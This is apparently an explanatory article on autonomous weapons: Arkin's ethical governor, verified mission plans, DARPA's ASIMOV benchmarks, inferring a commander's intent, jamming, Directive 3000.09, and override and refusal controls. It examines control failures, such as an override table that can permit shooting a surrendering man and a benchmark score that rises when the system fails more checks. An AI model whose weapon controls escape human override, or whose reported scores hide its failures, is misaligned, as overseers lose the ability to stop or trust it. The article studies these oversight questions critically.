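In the second case, the drone finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. No prohibition applies to the convoy itself, and the drone has orders to engage enemy convoys, so the search begins with the GBU-12. It rejects release points where the blast would damage the hospital, which the coded law of war forbids, or the apartment building, which would be too much harm for this target. It finds a point where the blast would damage neither building, and the governor approves the bomb, even though it may kill anyone in the taxi.

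### Weaknesses of the design

The search is flawed because, once the bomb passed, the governor never evaluated the Hellfire, which has a hundredth of the bomb's radius of harm to civilians and would probably have spared the taxi. But one Hellfire has only a 20% chance of stopping the convoy, and firing all four would raise that to about 59% if the shots are independent. A commander could reasonably prefer the bomb's 90%, and the law does not require an army to choose a weapon that will probably fail.

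But suppose the Hellfire had an 85% chance. The governor would still drop the bomb, because its 90% chance ranks it first. That is hard to reconcile with the duty to choose means that keep civilian harm low. Comparing all the weapons before choosing one would be easy to program, but the programmers would then have to specify how much effectiveness an army should give up to save a taxi driver, which the existing design doesn't require.

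It is also unclear from these figures whether people in the hospital and the apartments would be safe. To stop the convoy, the bomb has to land within 1,000 feet of it, and civilians are at risk up to 2,000 feet from the impact. The people inside would therefore be safe only if both buildings were more than 1,000 feet from the convoy. Otherwise, they might be hurt even if the walls stood. The group reports low civilian casualties, but its account of how the drone spared the buildings concerns structural damage.

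People set the **necessity scores** by hand, and these scores affect how much collateral damage the governor allows. The group describes the targets in this area as level 2, or relatively low, when it sets up the demonstration, but as moderate when it discusses the convoy. If "moderate" means level 3, the change makes medium collateral damage acceptable. At level 5 the table permits "high" damage with no upper limit, so anyone who can label a target as level 5 can remove the governor's limit on collateral damage. The military advantage of an attack can also change by the minute, and a hand-set score may not keep up. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, concludes that no known ethical governor could work out whether a response is proportionate. Arkin's prototype takes its answer from a table in which people have already made that judgement.

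The rule on cultural property is cruder than the law it represents. The law protects certain monuments, places of worship and works of art from attack, with some exceptions. It doesn't protect enemy soldiers standing near them, and an ordinary cemetery may not qualify at all. The governor, however, forbids firing at anyone near a listed site. If there were a listed shrine beside the depot road, the robot could not fire a single aimed round at a man next to it, even with no risk to the shrine. This errs on the side of restraint, but an enemy who learned the rule could exploit it. The rule also spares people for the wrong reason. If the same funeral took place in an unmarked field, only the carnage estimate would protect the civilian mourners.

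All of this depends on accurate perception, which Arkin's group had to assume. If the camera software labels a farmer "combatant, 0.97", no later step is designed to catch the mistake, and the governor will search for the most effective way to kill him.

The demonstrations show that a program can hold legal rules in a readable form, block an attack that breaks one, and report which one. But the designers picked both cases and supplied correct inputs, so the simulations can't show how often a governor would be right on a real road. In a comment on Park's synopsis, the lawyer Sarah Knuckey suggests that other lawyers may find Arkin overly optimistic, since they were still arguing about what distinction and direct participation in hostilities mean. Philip Alston, who also comments there, doubts that the laws of war can become "programmable formulae" and thinks research like this has mainly helped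 to soothe consciences. In a passage that Schneier quotes, Arkin called these first steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision". When asked whether the Pentagon would use the software, he told Communications of the ACM to ask the Pentagon.

### Proving that a mission obeys its limits

Later researchers have sought stronger guarantees than a couple of successful demonstrations can provide. Ordinary testing can miss small errors with large effects. Nallur describes a humanoid robot that Vanderelst and Winfield programmed with Asimov's three laws, each as a numerical penalty. A typing error in the code could have reversed the robot's priorities. *Formal verification* addresses this by proving mathematically that a program has a given property. Dennis and colleagues (2016) used a form of it called model checking, in which software works through the possible states of a mathematical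 model. They verified that an autonomous aircraft would choose a plan that broke no ethical rule or, if every plan broke some, the one that broke the fewest. Nallur objects that the proof holds only for the situation the designers foresaw. On the depot road, the proof would cover the rifleman and the farmers if someone had put them in the model, but perhaps not a child who wanders up to look at the robot.

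Don Brutzman of the US Naval Postgraduate School, who has worked on underwater robots for decades, puts the ethical limits into the robot's orders. *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022) describes a mission as a chart of goals joined by arrows. Each goal can have three outcomes. The robot succeeds and goes on to the next goal, fails beyond recovery and usually aborts, or recognises that carrying on would break an ethical constraint. The third outcome is separate from failure because it often needs to lead to a different next step.

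For the depot road, the first goal might be "watch the road until dawn". If an armed man appears, the robot moves to the goal "warn him". If he raises his hands, the constraint exit leads to "hold fire and call the operator". A commander can read the whole mission as a diagram, and software can translate it into a formal logic and check it. According to Brutzman and colleagues, the check can establish that the chosen vehicle can complete the goals and that no path through the mission breaks a constraint. A constraint can also require the robot to consult a human commander before it uses lethal force.

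This suits armies better than Arkin's design in one way, since a commander can see before launch what the robot will do at each branch, and it is easier to trace a failure to the person who drew the chart. But the proof relies on somebody entering a property called "canIdentify", which states that a vehicle can recognise when it is about to break a particular constraint. Arkin's governor takes in a degree of certainty, whereas this property is either true or false, so a camera that recognises nine surrenders in ten has to be recorded as either able or unable to recognise them. Brutzman and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the vehicle can recognise violations. They also assume that the mission plan has already settled any conflict between ethical priorities, so their design has no equivalent of Arkin's search for a proportionate attack.

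A proof also can't show that a constraint is sensible. The ban on targets near cultural landmarks would pass any formal check and still be a poor version of the law. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), which is about robots in general, describes a way to look for such flaws. A language model writes a rule in ordinary English, invents a situation that tests it, and then amends the rule. This method might well find the case of the man beside the shrine, but it is much harder to prove anything about rules written in ordinary English.

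### DARPA's ASIMOV programme

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is instead trying to measure how ethically a finished system behaves. Its programme is called ASIMOV, for "Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values". (The robot constitutions project uses the same name for its own, unrelated tests.) DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts, including ones for Lockheed Martin, Saab and the University of New South Wales. The contractors develop numerical benchmarks for how ethically difficult a situation is and how ready a system is to handle it, but they don't build weapons or autonomous systems. DARPA's *ASIMOV* page describes adherence to the commander's intent as a key part of the work. The programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible". The programme lasts 24 months, according to Keller's *COVAR to explore ethical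 use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, so it should be close to its end by late 2026.

Two published papers probably came out of the programme, though neither names it. Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) wrote *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* at the University of New South Wales, which says it holds an ASIMOV contract jointly with Arizona State University (UNSW, 2025). They asked how a computer could weigh ethical considerations during thousands of simulated battles, when no human has time to do so in each one. They propose calculating the weights from how much each consideration varies between simulations.

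They tried three formulas on two invented scenarios. Scenario 1 scored 15 for force protection, which stands for the military advantage of attacking, and 4 for proportionality. Scenario 2 scored 8 and 10. A higher total means the scenario is a better one for using the weapon.

| Formula | Weight on force protection | Weight on proportionality | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information content | 0.54 | 0.46 | 9.94 | 8.92 |
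| Difference from other considerations | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| Distance from an expert's expectations | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | 9.86 |

On the same data, two formulas favour scenario 1 and the third strongly favours scenario 2. Akay and colleagues take this as evidence that human judgement should go into the weights, and only the third formula includes any. But that formula gives proportionality a high weight because the simulations surprised the expert, and surprise is a strange reason to give more weight to harm to civilians.

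A worse problem with the basic idea is that casualties count for less if they are high in every scenario. Akay and colleagues write that such casualties don't help to tell the scenarios apart. This is reasonable for ranking options when the army must pick one, but it is a bad basis for deciding whether to fire at all, and the paper suggests that an autonomous system could use the method for that decision. Arkin's hand-set table is arbitrary, but a lawyer can at least read it and object to it.

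The other paper, *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), has a more useful result, a benchmark that breaks five broad principles, such as "responsible" and "governable", into 135 things that a simulation can measure. Every test has a difficulty from 0 to 100, and a system that passes earns that difficulty as its score. A separate "confidence" figure records how often it passes. Diller, Barnes and colleagues acknowledge DARPA funding, and several of them work at Kitware, which says it has a $3.9 million ASIMOV contract (Kitware, 2024). They used a simulator made by Duality AI, which says it is a partner of two ASIMOV teams (Duality AI, 2025).

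These scores can rise when a system performs worse. In the paper's worked example, a system passes three checks with difficulties of 30, 80 and 50, and its overall score is the lowest of these, 30. On the next run it fails the easiest check, and its score rises to 50 because failed checks are left out of the calculation. Only the confidence figure falls, from 100% to 66%, so a general who saw the score alone would think the system had improved. The name "ethical difficulty" can also mislead. In the example for recognising vehicles, it depends on rain, fog, altitude and the time of day. Fog makes a farmer harder to see without making it harder to decide whether his death would be excessive.

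Diller and colleagues tried the benchmark on a simulated drone that searched for military targets such as a mobile radar, in 215 configurations with different approach directions, concealment and numbers of civilians nearby. The drone distinguished civilians from enemies well and usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets close to bystanders, even in the easy configurations, and they concluded that nobody should deploy it where bystanders are likely. It did this because none of the conditions the paper lists for engaging a target concerns bystanders. The drone only had to be confident of what it saw, see it from several angles and label it consistently from frame to frame. A prohibition of the kind Arkin's group wrote in 2009 might have fixed this, but Diller and colleagues did not test a drone that had one.

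## Understanding what the operator intends

Diller and colleagues' drone marked targets next to bystanders. A soldier given the same list of conditions would probably not have done so, because the soldier would assume that whoever wrote the list did not want bystanders dead. Under Payne's rule that a warbot should understand its user's intentions, a machine would have to make the same assumption.

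Suppose the operator of the road robot types "hold the road" and activates it. Taken literally, the order requires the robot to stay on the road and stop anyone from taking it. The operator's purpose is to keep enemy raiders from driving down it. The commander's wider intent is for the depot to keep supplying a brigade until it attacks on Friday. If the operator learned that the army had emptied the depot overnight, they would probably not want the robot to kill anyone to protect it.

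Usually all of these agree, or orders would hardly work. When they don't, the robot needs to determine whose intention counts. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets American policy on military AI, defines the chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals" who exercise authority for a lawful purpose. On that definition, an operator's wish to have the rifleman killed out of revenge doesn't count as an order. Whether the robot should refuse an order it has understood is a separate problem.

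Guessing what the operator would want is the most useful and most dangerous of these abilities. Devitt imagines a child walking into a building after someone has launched a weapon at it. For most of the history of long-range weapons, the shot would have landed, and people would have regarded the death as terrible but not immoral. If the weapon could abort or steer away, Devitt thinks preventing the harm seems just, and almost any operator would agree. Devitt also imagines a weapon that calculates, faster than a person could, which corner of a building to hit to do the least harm, and asks whether humans would still be in meaningful control of it.

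The weapon only has to guess that its operator does not want to kill a child in order to abort, but it has to decide whom to endanger in order to pick a corner. An army could therefore let a robot act on guesses about the operator's wishes when it holds fire, but not when it attacks something new. Under this rule, the drones whose assigned tank formation has scattered should ask for instructions or go home. They might infer that the commander would want any enemy tank destroyed, but according to Just Security, hunting for single tanks would arguably break the chain of human judgement behind the original choice. The army would miss the chance to destroy some tanks, and a robot that holds fire on a bad guess could let raiders into the depot.

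### How armies pass on a purpose

Armies had this problem with people long before they had robots. When a plan goes wrong and the officer who made it is out of reach, a sergeant has to decide what to do. The usual solution is to include the commander's intent in the order, meaning the purpose of the task and the situation the commander wants at the end, so that subordinates can change the plan and still pursue its aim. Mission command, which Payne compared to delegating to a robot, depends on such statements and grew largely out of the nineteenth-century Prussian army.

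For the depot, an order of this kind might be "Hold the road until Friday evening so that the depot can supply the brigade." If raiders leave the road and cross the fields, a sergeant with this order knows to go after them, while one told only to "hold the road" might stay put.

A one-sentence order is enough because the sergeant and commander have studied the same doctrine and exercised together, and the sergeant has some idea of how much risk this commander likes to take. Nobody has to explain that a depot matters because of what is in it, or that "hold the road" does not mean shooting at the army's own fuel trucks. Armies also check understanding through a *backbrief*, in which the subordinate tells the commander how they mean to carry out the order, so the commander can correct a misunderstanding before anyone moves.

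A robot that runs on a language model may have much of this general knowledge, since models train on enormous amounts of text, but it will not know that this particular commander hates losing vehicles. Backbriefs would work quite well for robots. Before activation, the robot could state what it took the order to mean and what it would do if farmers came, if raiders left the road, or if a convoy was late. The robot might explain its plans fluently and then act differently, so the operator would also want to see it handle those cases in simulation.

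The operator also has to learn how the robot behaves. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes American plans for a headquarters that would bring the military's scattered drone efforts together and start operating by October 2027. The memo, dated November 30, 2026, gave officials until December 4 to direct the armed services on career fields for robotics. People who spend years working with the same machines would be better able to predict how those machines interpret an order, though a software update could make some of that experience useless.

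### Working backwards from an order

A machine can infer a goal by asking which goal would best explain what a person said and did. It starts with a list of candidate goals and a probability for each, based on what it already knows. It then weighs each goal by how likely someone with that goal would have been to give this order. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a goal *g* after the order is

P(*g* | order) = P(order | *g*) P(*g*) / Σ P(order | *g′*) P(*g′*),

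where the sum runs over all the candidate goals. The operator's behaviour can update the result in the same way.

Suppose a robot is ordered to "hold the road" and considers three possible goals behind the order. The commander might want to keep the enemy away from the depot, keep the road open for the army's own trucks, or keep everybody off the road because engineers have mined it further along. A commander with either of the last two goals could have given a plainer order, such as "keep the road open" or "close the road". At dawn the operator let two farmers walk past without sending any instruction, which would be odd if the road was mined.

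| What the commander wants | Probability before the order | Chance of saying "hold the road" | Probability after the order | Chance of letting farmers pass | Probability after farmers pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy kept from the depot | 50% | 60% | 67% | 90% | 76% |
| Road open for own trucks | 30% | 30% | 20% | 90% | 23% |
| Everybody off a mined road | 20% | 30% | 13% | 10% | 2% |

The robot now has a best guess about what the commander intends, but what it should do depends on how much harm a wrong guess would cause. Say enemy trucks are approaching, and the robot could push a wrecked lorry across the road. Blocking the road loses 100 points if the commander needs it for a supply convoy, and nothing otherwise. Leaving it open loses 40 points if the commander wants to keep the enemy from the depot, and nothing otherwise. The expected loss is about 23 points for blocking the road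 (23% of 100) and 30 for leaving it open (76% of 40). If the delay from asking the operator would lose 5 points, the robot should ask. If the trucks are so close that the delay would lose more than 23 points, it should block the road on its best guess.

In the evening the farmers walk back. The robot is 98% sure that it can let them through, but if the road is mined they will die. If their deaths count as a loss of 1,000 points, letting them through has an expected loss of 17, so the robot should still ask the operator, which counts as a loss of 5. If the operator does not answer, the robot should turn the farmers back, assuming that an unnecessary detour counts as a loss of about 10 points for them. A robot that acted whenever it was 95% sure would have let them through.

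The hard part of this calculation is choosing the inputs. The robot treated the operator's silence at dawn as permission, though the operator may have been asleep. If there was an even chance that nobody was watching the screen, the probability that the road is mined is about 8% instead of 2%, and the expected loss from letting the farmers through rises from 17 to about 82.

Bayes' rule also gives no weight to a goal that nobody put on the list. The commander might only want to delay the raiders until dark and then pull the robot out. If that goal is missing, the robot will still divide all the probability among the other three and may give a very high probability to a wrong one. Designers can add an entry for "something else", which gains weight when every listed goal explains the operator's behaviour badly. For example, an instruction to be ready to leave at eight o'clock fits none of the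 three. But "something else" does not tell the robot what to do, so it can reasonably only ask or stop.

Language models normally interpret an order in one pass instead of filling in a table like this, and any probabilities are implicit. They can handle far more possible meanings than an engineer could list, but the operator can't as easily see which meanings they considered or how close the decision was.

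### Three ways to fail

*Obeying the letter* means satisfying the words of an order while its purpose fails. The road robot stays on the road and nobody takes it, but the raiders walk to the depot through the fields. Adding the purpose to the order helps, provided that the robot can tell when following the words would no longer achieve that purpose.

A robot can also *achieve the goal by means the operator would reject*. It could protect the depot by burning down the farmhouse that raiders might use for cover. This robot has understood the purpose, and stressing the depot's importance would make matters worse. It needs to know what else the operator cares about. Prohibitions such as Arkin's cover only the means that somebody thought of beforehand. For the others, the robot has to notice that a plan is drastic and ask the operator before acting. The law of war also forbids some means even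 if the operator would accept them.

The last failure is *acting on an intention that has since changed*. On Monday the robot correctly understands that the commander wants raiders shot. On Wednesday the two sides agree to a ceasefire, but the message doesn't reach the robot, and it fires on soldiers walking home. People can make the same mistake. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese lieutenant, understood his orders well, but he kept fighting on the Philippine island of Lubang until 1974 because he thought the news of peace was a trick. He stopped only when his former commander came to release him from his orders.

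The remedies can conflict. A robot that reads every order strictly is less likely to burn down a farmhouse but more likely to stay on the road while the depot falls. A single score therefore cannot measure how well a robot understands intent, because improving its understanding in one respect may worsen it in another.

### Creativity and predictability

Payne wanted the robot to work creatively towards its user's goals. This is useful in a guard robot, since an enemy will soon learn to predict a machine that always does the same thing. But the operator also needs to know what the robot might do. In the ICRC's view, the operator has to assess every possible strike before activating the robot.

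Nobody can check every course of action the robot might take. If it chooses among five options at each of 12 points during the night, it can take about 244 million different paths. The operator can only check the limits that apply to every path. Similarly, a chess program never moves a rook diagonally, even though its opponent, and often its programmer, can't predict its next move.

An army could divide decisions the same way, fixing the targets, weapons, area and hours while letting the robot choose its route and position. The comparison with chess is imperfect, though, because the limits on a robot, unlike the rules of chess, are incomplete. The robot may find a clever new firing position next to a farmhouse, and the enemy's return fire may then kill the family inside. The robot would still have stayed within all its limits, because the operator set them without considering this danger.

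A better way to reconcile creativity with checking is to give robots more freedom when a human has time to review their plans. A robot that thinks of a new plan on Tuesday for defending a road on Friday can send it to the operator and wait for a reply, which is impossible when it has two seconds to decide whether to fire. Armies could therefore allow a lot of creativity in planning and very little in decisions to fire. Just Security notes that the company Scale AI has described "agentic warfare", in which AI systems plan, test and carry out actions in several steps, and says it is unclear where such systems would fall under the Pentagon's definitions. If the planning software also controls the weapon, there will be no pause for review before it fires unless designers build one in.

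Questions also take up the operator's time. The arms maker Anduril, quoted in Just Security, describes teams of cheap autonomous systems under a single human operator. If that operator has 20 robots and each asks six questions an hour, a question arrives every 30 seconds. The operator will soon be approving them without thinking. In the road example, the 5-point penalty for asking therefore grows with every robot the army adds.

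### When the enemy jams the link

Jamming prevents the robot from asking its operator when it may most need to. The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that the first version of the Pentagon's directive, from 2012, already listed "communications degradation" among the causes of failure.

The robot's next action should depend on how much the operator decided before the link failed. Devitt compares a weapon to an arrow with stabilisers that return it to a path the archer has set. The archer no longer controls the arrow, but it still follows the archer's intent. A drone that loses its signal in the last seconds of a dive at a tank is similar, because a person has chosen that tank and little can change in the time left. The road robot, however, may face days of encounters the operator did not foresee.

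Devitt also describes an uncrewed aircraft that normally identifies a target using its own camera software, a human operator and separate intelligence reports. If jamming leaves it with only the camera, it may not have enough evidence to justify an attack and may have to withdraw. That is sensible for the aircraft, but if every robot withdraws when it loses its link, the raiders can clear the robots from the depot road with a jammer.

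An expiry time on the order is a reasonable compromise. Suppose there is a 2% chance each hour that the commander significantly changes the plan. After six hours without contact, the chance that the robot is following an outdated plan is about 11%, and after a day it is 38%. An army willing to accept a 10% chance would let the robot's authority to attack lapse after about five hours. The robot could then stay on the road, watch, broadcast warnings and keep trying to call. The right expiry time would vary a great deal, since plans change more often during ceasefire talks than in a quiet month.

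A working link can also carry false messages. Devitt imagines an enemy feeding a tank crew false data about civilians in front of their target. Civilians happen to be there, so the crew's belief is reasonable but true only by luck. An enemy could also send the road robot a forged order. An army might let the robot obey an unverified message to hold fire but require proof of the sender's identity for one that permits an attack. Raiders could then get past the robot with a forged order to hold fire, but they could not use a forged order to make it attack the farmers.

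### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, comes closer than any of the proposed robot laws to making intent a practical requirement. Testing must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its attacks within limits on time, area and other conditions that are "consistent with commander and operator intentions". A weapon that can't do this must end the attack or get further input from the operator before continuing.

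This requires less understanding from the robot than Payne's rule does. A commander can express an intention as a boundary on a map and a time limit, and a robot that stops at both has complied with this part of the directive without inferring anything. That makes the requirement much easier to test. Most of the difficulty falls to the people who set the limits, because they have to foresee that the raiders might use the fields.

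The fallback of stopping or asking the operator works only if the robot can tell that it is outside those intentions. A robot can detect that it has left its area, but one that has confidently mistaken "keep the enemy from the depot" for "keep everybody off the road" has no reason to stop or ask. When jamming has cut off the operator, the robot can only stop. The wording also treats the commander's and operator's intentions as the same, so it does not help a robot whose operator wants revenge.

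Other provisions deal with cases where the operator misunderstands the robot. Controls must show clearly which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take, give feedback on the system's status, and include clear procedures for switching functions on and off. An approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets take it beyond its original approval. A new language model in the road robot could well require such a review, because it might interpret the same order differently.

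The 2023 text of the directive doesn't require a human operator to be in the loop when the military uses autonomous capabilities, and CSIS noted that the previous version didn't either. But in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official said that under the directive an operator "has always been in the loop".

The White House memorandum, signed in June, gave the Pentagon until September 3, 2026 to update the directive. Just Security still described the update as pending in July, and public reporting doesn't make clear whether the Pentagon has issued it since. The memorandum indicates that the new text should require military AI to be "steerable", meaning that people can shape the system's internal behaviour to pursue given objectives, and "controllable", meaning that they can monitor and correct it. The road robot could be very steerable and still become completely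 uncontrollable once an enemy jams its link.

The speed of the revision worried some in Congress. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports on a letter from Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former marine, who warned that weaker safeguards would risk friendly fire and harm to civilians. He also feared that an adversary might manipulate hastily fielded weapons to cause such incidents, so that host countries would restrict American use of their bases. Michael Horowitz, who was responsible for the 2023 revision, was less concerned. He told NOTUS that the existing text could adapt to new technology and that the military would put reliability first, but he thought it would be useful for Congress to write the human role in decisions about force into law.

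Congress has started to do something like this. According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, the 2026 defence act makes the Pentagon report any waiver of the directive to the defence committees, with the reasons and expected duration. The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its draft of the 2027 act. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would require autonomous weapons to allow supervision and intervention, include a fail-safe for manual control, and record the data and logic behind their choice of targets. It would also require the military to keep a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

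The register could be the most useful part for questions of intent. An ordinary fault report would not capture the case of a robot that held the road while raiders crossed the fields, and engineers would learn a lot from a few hundred such cases. But the House committee's version does much less, mainly requiring the Pentagon to update the directive, and the Arms Control Association considered it uncertain whether the Senate text would pass the full Congress. In late October, *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry* (Price, 2026) reported that Congress was still considering safeguards.

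### Testing whether a machine has understood

A robot has understood its commander's intent only if it would have acted differently had the intent been different. A robot that protects a depot whatever its orders will look obedient as long as the commander wants the depot protected, even if it has understood nothing. This test comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's idea that to know something, a person must be *tracking* it, meaning that they would not have believed it if it were false. Devitt applies the idea to recognising civilians, but it applies equally well to orders.

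Testers could give the robot the order "hold the road" twice, with different background information. In one version a supply convoy is due at noon, and in the other engineers have just mined the far end. The robot would pass only if it behaved correctly in both. A robot that always does the same thing might get half of the scenarios right if they were scored separately, but it would fail every pair in which the right actions differ.

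Testers would also need pairs in which the information is missing, to see whether the robot asks, and pairs in which the plan changes halfway through. They should block its view or disable its gun and check whether it reports this, because a commander who wrongly believes a robot is holding the road is worse off than one who knows nobody is. They should also count unnecessary questions, since a robot could otherwise pass the tests by asking about everything.

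Such a test needs many trials. If a robot handles 300 independent cases without a mistake, the testers can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 1%. This estimate applies only to orders and situations like those in the test.

The military simulations so far give only indirect evidence. Diller and colleagues' drone applied fixed conditions and never had to interpret an order. The language models that marked surrendering soldiers as targets in the Vals AI tests may have misread the picture or misunderstood what their user would want, and the marks don't show which. An army would need to know, because better cameras might correct a misread picture but not a misunderstood order.

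## Refusing unlawful orders and overriding the robot

A robot can correctly understand an order that nobody should carry out. Suppose the commander tells the road robot to shoot the wounded sniper in the ditch, who can no longer fight. The robot has found the right man and understood what the commander wants, but a soldier given the same order would have a duty to disobey it.

### Whether a robot should be able to refuse

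Members of the armed forces "are bound to obey only lawful orders", according to a 1976 US Air Force pamphlet that Arkin and colleagues quote. A soldier who carries out an unlawful order can plead that he was only obeying, but the plea fails if he knew the order was unlawful or if a person of ordinary sense would have known. It would fail for the sniper, but might succeed for a soldier who fired a burst at the rifleman with the farmers beside him, because lawyers could disagree about whether the expected harm was excessive.

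Arkin and colleagues ask whether an autonomous weapon has a right, or even a responsibility, to refuse an unethical order, and answer with "an unequivocal yes". In Arkin's design, this means that a prohibition in the ethical governor overrides any order to fire, though "right" and "responsibility" are odd words for a machine that no court can punish. To refuse an order to shoot a wounded man, for example, the robot has to recognise that he is wounded, but it doesn't have to judge the commander.

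The best argument for letting robots refuse orders is that a commander who wants to massacre a village needs many soldiers to do it, and some may refuse. Robots that obey every order would remove that obstacle. But robots should be able to refuse only orders to use force. If a robot could also refuse an order to cease fire, nobody could count on being able to stop it.

One objection is that the robot may misjudge. Imagine that 5 of every 1,000 orders to attack are unlawful, and that the robot catches 4 of them but also wrongly refuses 2% of the lawful ones. About 20 of its roughly 24 refusals will be mistakes. Each mistake might only let an enemy escape, or it might get people in the depot killed. Worse, commanders would learn to treat every refusal as a fault and override it, including the four that were right.

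An enemy could also learn to trigger refusals, for instance by gathering beside a shrine. Soldiers have this problem too, since fighters who hide among civilians are relying on the other side to obey the law. But a platoon may recognize a trick after seeing it once, while every robot with the same software will keep responding to it the same way until an engineer changes the code.

Commanders may not want a weapon that can refuse orders. But they already work with subordinates who can refuse and rifles that jam, so the possibility of refusal is probably not enough to rule a robot out. An unexpected refusal in the middle of a raid is a more serious problem, and it would help if commanders found out during planning which attacks the robot would block.

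### The responsibility advisor

Arkin, Wagner and Duncan designed the responsibility advisor partly for this purpose. It is a program that takes the operator through the robot's rules before a mission and records who has accepted responsibility for them. They built part of it into their laboratory's mission-planning software, where it works in five steps:

1. **Training check.** The operator enters a name, a military ID number and the date of their latest training, and the program checks these against a server.
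2. **Choice of mission.** The operator picks from a library of missions that a commander has already approved, and can read each one's summary and history.
3. **Obligations.** The program shows each order to use force in plain language, one at a time, and the operator has to accept it before going on. It also shows related cases from the news, with the laws that apply.
4. **Changed prohibitions.** The operator reviews and accepts any prohibition that is new or different since their training.
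5. **Signature.** The operator types their name to accept responsibility, and the program passes the rules to the governor.

In this scheme, the operator shares responsibility with the people who write the rules of engagement and those who translate them into code. Arkin and colleagues point out that badly worded or badly explained rules have contributed to needless deaths among human soldiers.

The fourth step leaves out prohibitions that haven't changed, on the assumption that the operator remembers them from training. The larger weakness is that operators accept each rule by ticking a box, which they can do without reading it. Their signature shows only that they reached the last screen. Asking them what the robot would do if two farmers walked past would test whether they understood the rules.

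In the feasibility test, one experimenter played a naive user who tried to run two missions. One was the Taliban funeral from the governor's demonstration. The advisor correctly showed the user that the mission obliged them to fire on the targets but prohibited firing near cultural property.

The other mission came from a video called "Apache Rules the Night". Insurgents are planting a roadside bomb when an American helicopter fires on three of them, killing two and wounding the third. Someone then tells the pilot to kill the wounded man, which Arkin and colleagues thought probably violated the laws of war. In a similar mission with an uncrewed aircraft, the advisor displayed the user's obligations towards prisoners, which they counted as a success.

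This shows that the program put the right text on the screen. It can't show whether real operators would read the text or behave differently afterwards, because the only user was an experimenter playing the role. Arkin and colleagues were planning to compare advised and unadvised users, which would have been a much better test. Even a perfect briefing might not have saved the man in the video, because the order to kill him came in the middle of the mission. The governor would have had to block that shot, which it could have done only if the robot's cameras showed that he was wounded.

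### Two people to permit, one to stop

A human can override the governor, either to allow force it has forbidden or to forbid force it has allowed. Arkin and colleagues took their reasoning from the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who thought that leaders may break the laws of war only when catastrophe is imminent, and that they still bear the guilt if they do. On this view, the robot should follow the law whatever the consequences, and only people may decide to break it.

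An attack that the governor has blocked can go ahead only if two people, ideally the operator and the operator's immediate superior, each send a coded authorisation. The program lists every rule that the attack would break, and the operator must tick each one off. It then reports the override to higher authorities. Arkin and colleagues also wanted it to notify military lawyers and "International Authorities", which armies seem very unlikely to accept.

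The operator can prevent an attack immediately and alone, without reading any explanation first. The difference is sensible because an army that stops an attack by mistake can usually attack later, but it can't undo a killing.

The two-person rule is weak when the robot has refused an unlawful order, because the second person, the operator's immediate superior, may well have given that order. A military lawyer or an officer from another unit would be a better choice, but would take longer to reach. Arkin and colleagues suggest it may be wise not to let anyone permit blocked attacks, so that the system can err only by not firing. But then nobody could correct the governor when it wrongly blocked a lawful shot.

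The final permission to fire is the *exclusive-or* of the governor's decision and the override. That means the robot may fire when exactly one of the two is "on":

| Governor's decision | Operator's override | Final permission | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | Off | Do not fire | The governor's block stands |
| Do not fire | On | Fire | The operator forces an attack that the governor blocked |
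| Fire | Off | Fire | The attack goes ahead |
| Fire | On | Do not fire | The operator stops an attack that the governor allowed |

This logic is dangerous because the override reverses whatever the governor decides, and the governor can change its decision. If the governor has approved an attack on the rifleman and the operator switches on the override to stop it, the robot holds its fire. The rifleman then drops his weapon and raises his hands, so the governor changes its decision to "do not fire". Because the override is still on, the robot now has permission to shoot a man who is surrendering. The operator meant to stop the attack, and no second person has approved it.

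The reverse can also happen. If two people authorise a lawful attack that the governor has wrongly blocked, and the governor then corrects itself, their authorisation prevents the attack.

Elsewhere in the same paper, Arkin and colleagues describe the emergency stop as setting the permission to "false", which would be safe. But an engineer who copied the table would build in the fault. The repair is to use separate controls for permitting and stopping. If *G* is the governor's approval, *A* a two-person authorisation and *S* the stop, the robot should fire only when

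(*G* or *A*) and not *S*.

The stop then takes precedence, whatever else changes, until someone lifts it. The authorisation should cover one target and expire quickly, so that it can't permit an attack on the next person to come up the road. An army that didn't want anyone to overrule the governor could delete *A*. These measures don't help if the enemy has jammed the communications link.

### The responsibility gap

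If the robot shoots a farmer and nobody has overridden anything, it may be unclear whom to blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that the operator of a learning machine can't predict what it will do, so that blaming the operator is unjust. Matthias called this the "responsibility gap". Sparrow made a similar argument against autonomous weapons in an article called *Killer Robots*. Put together, the argument runs roughly like this:

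1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can justly answer for the wrongful deaths it causes.
2. People can justly answer only for what they could foresee and control.
3. Neither the designers nor the commander can sufficiently foresee or control what a highly autonomous weapon does.
4. The weapon can't answer for itself, because punishing a machine achieves nothing.
5. Armies therefore may not use such weapons.

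Arkin and colleagues reject the third premise. In their design, the ethical rules are explicit statements that people can inspect. One component can change the rules based on experience, but only between missions, and the operator sees every change before the next mission. If the robot breaks the law, investigators can look up the information it acted on, and responsibility falls on the people who designed, deployed and commanded it.

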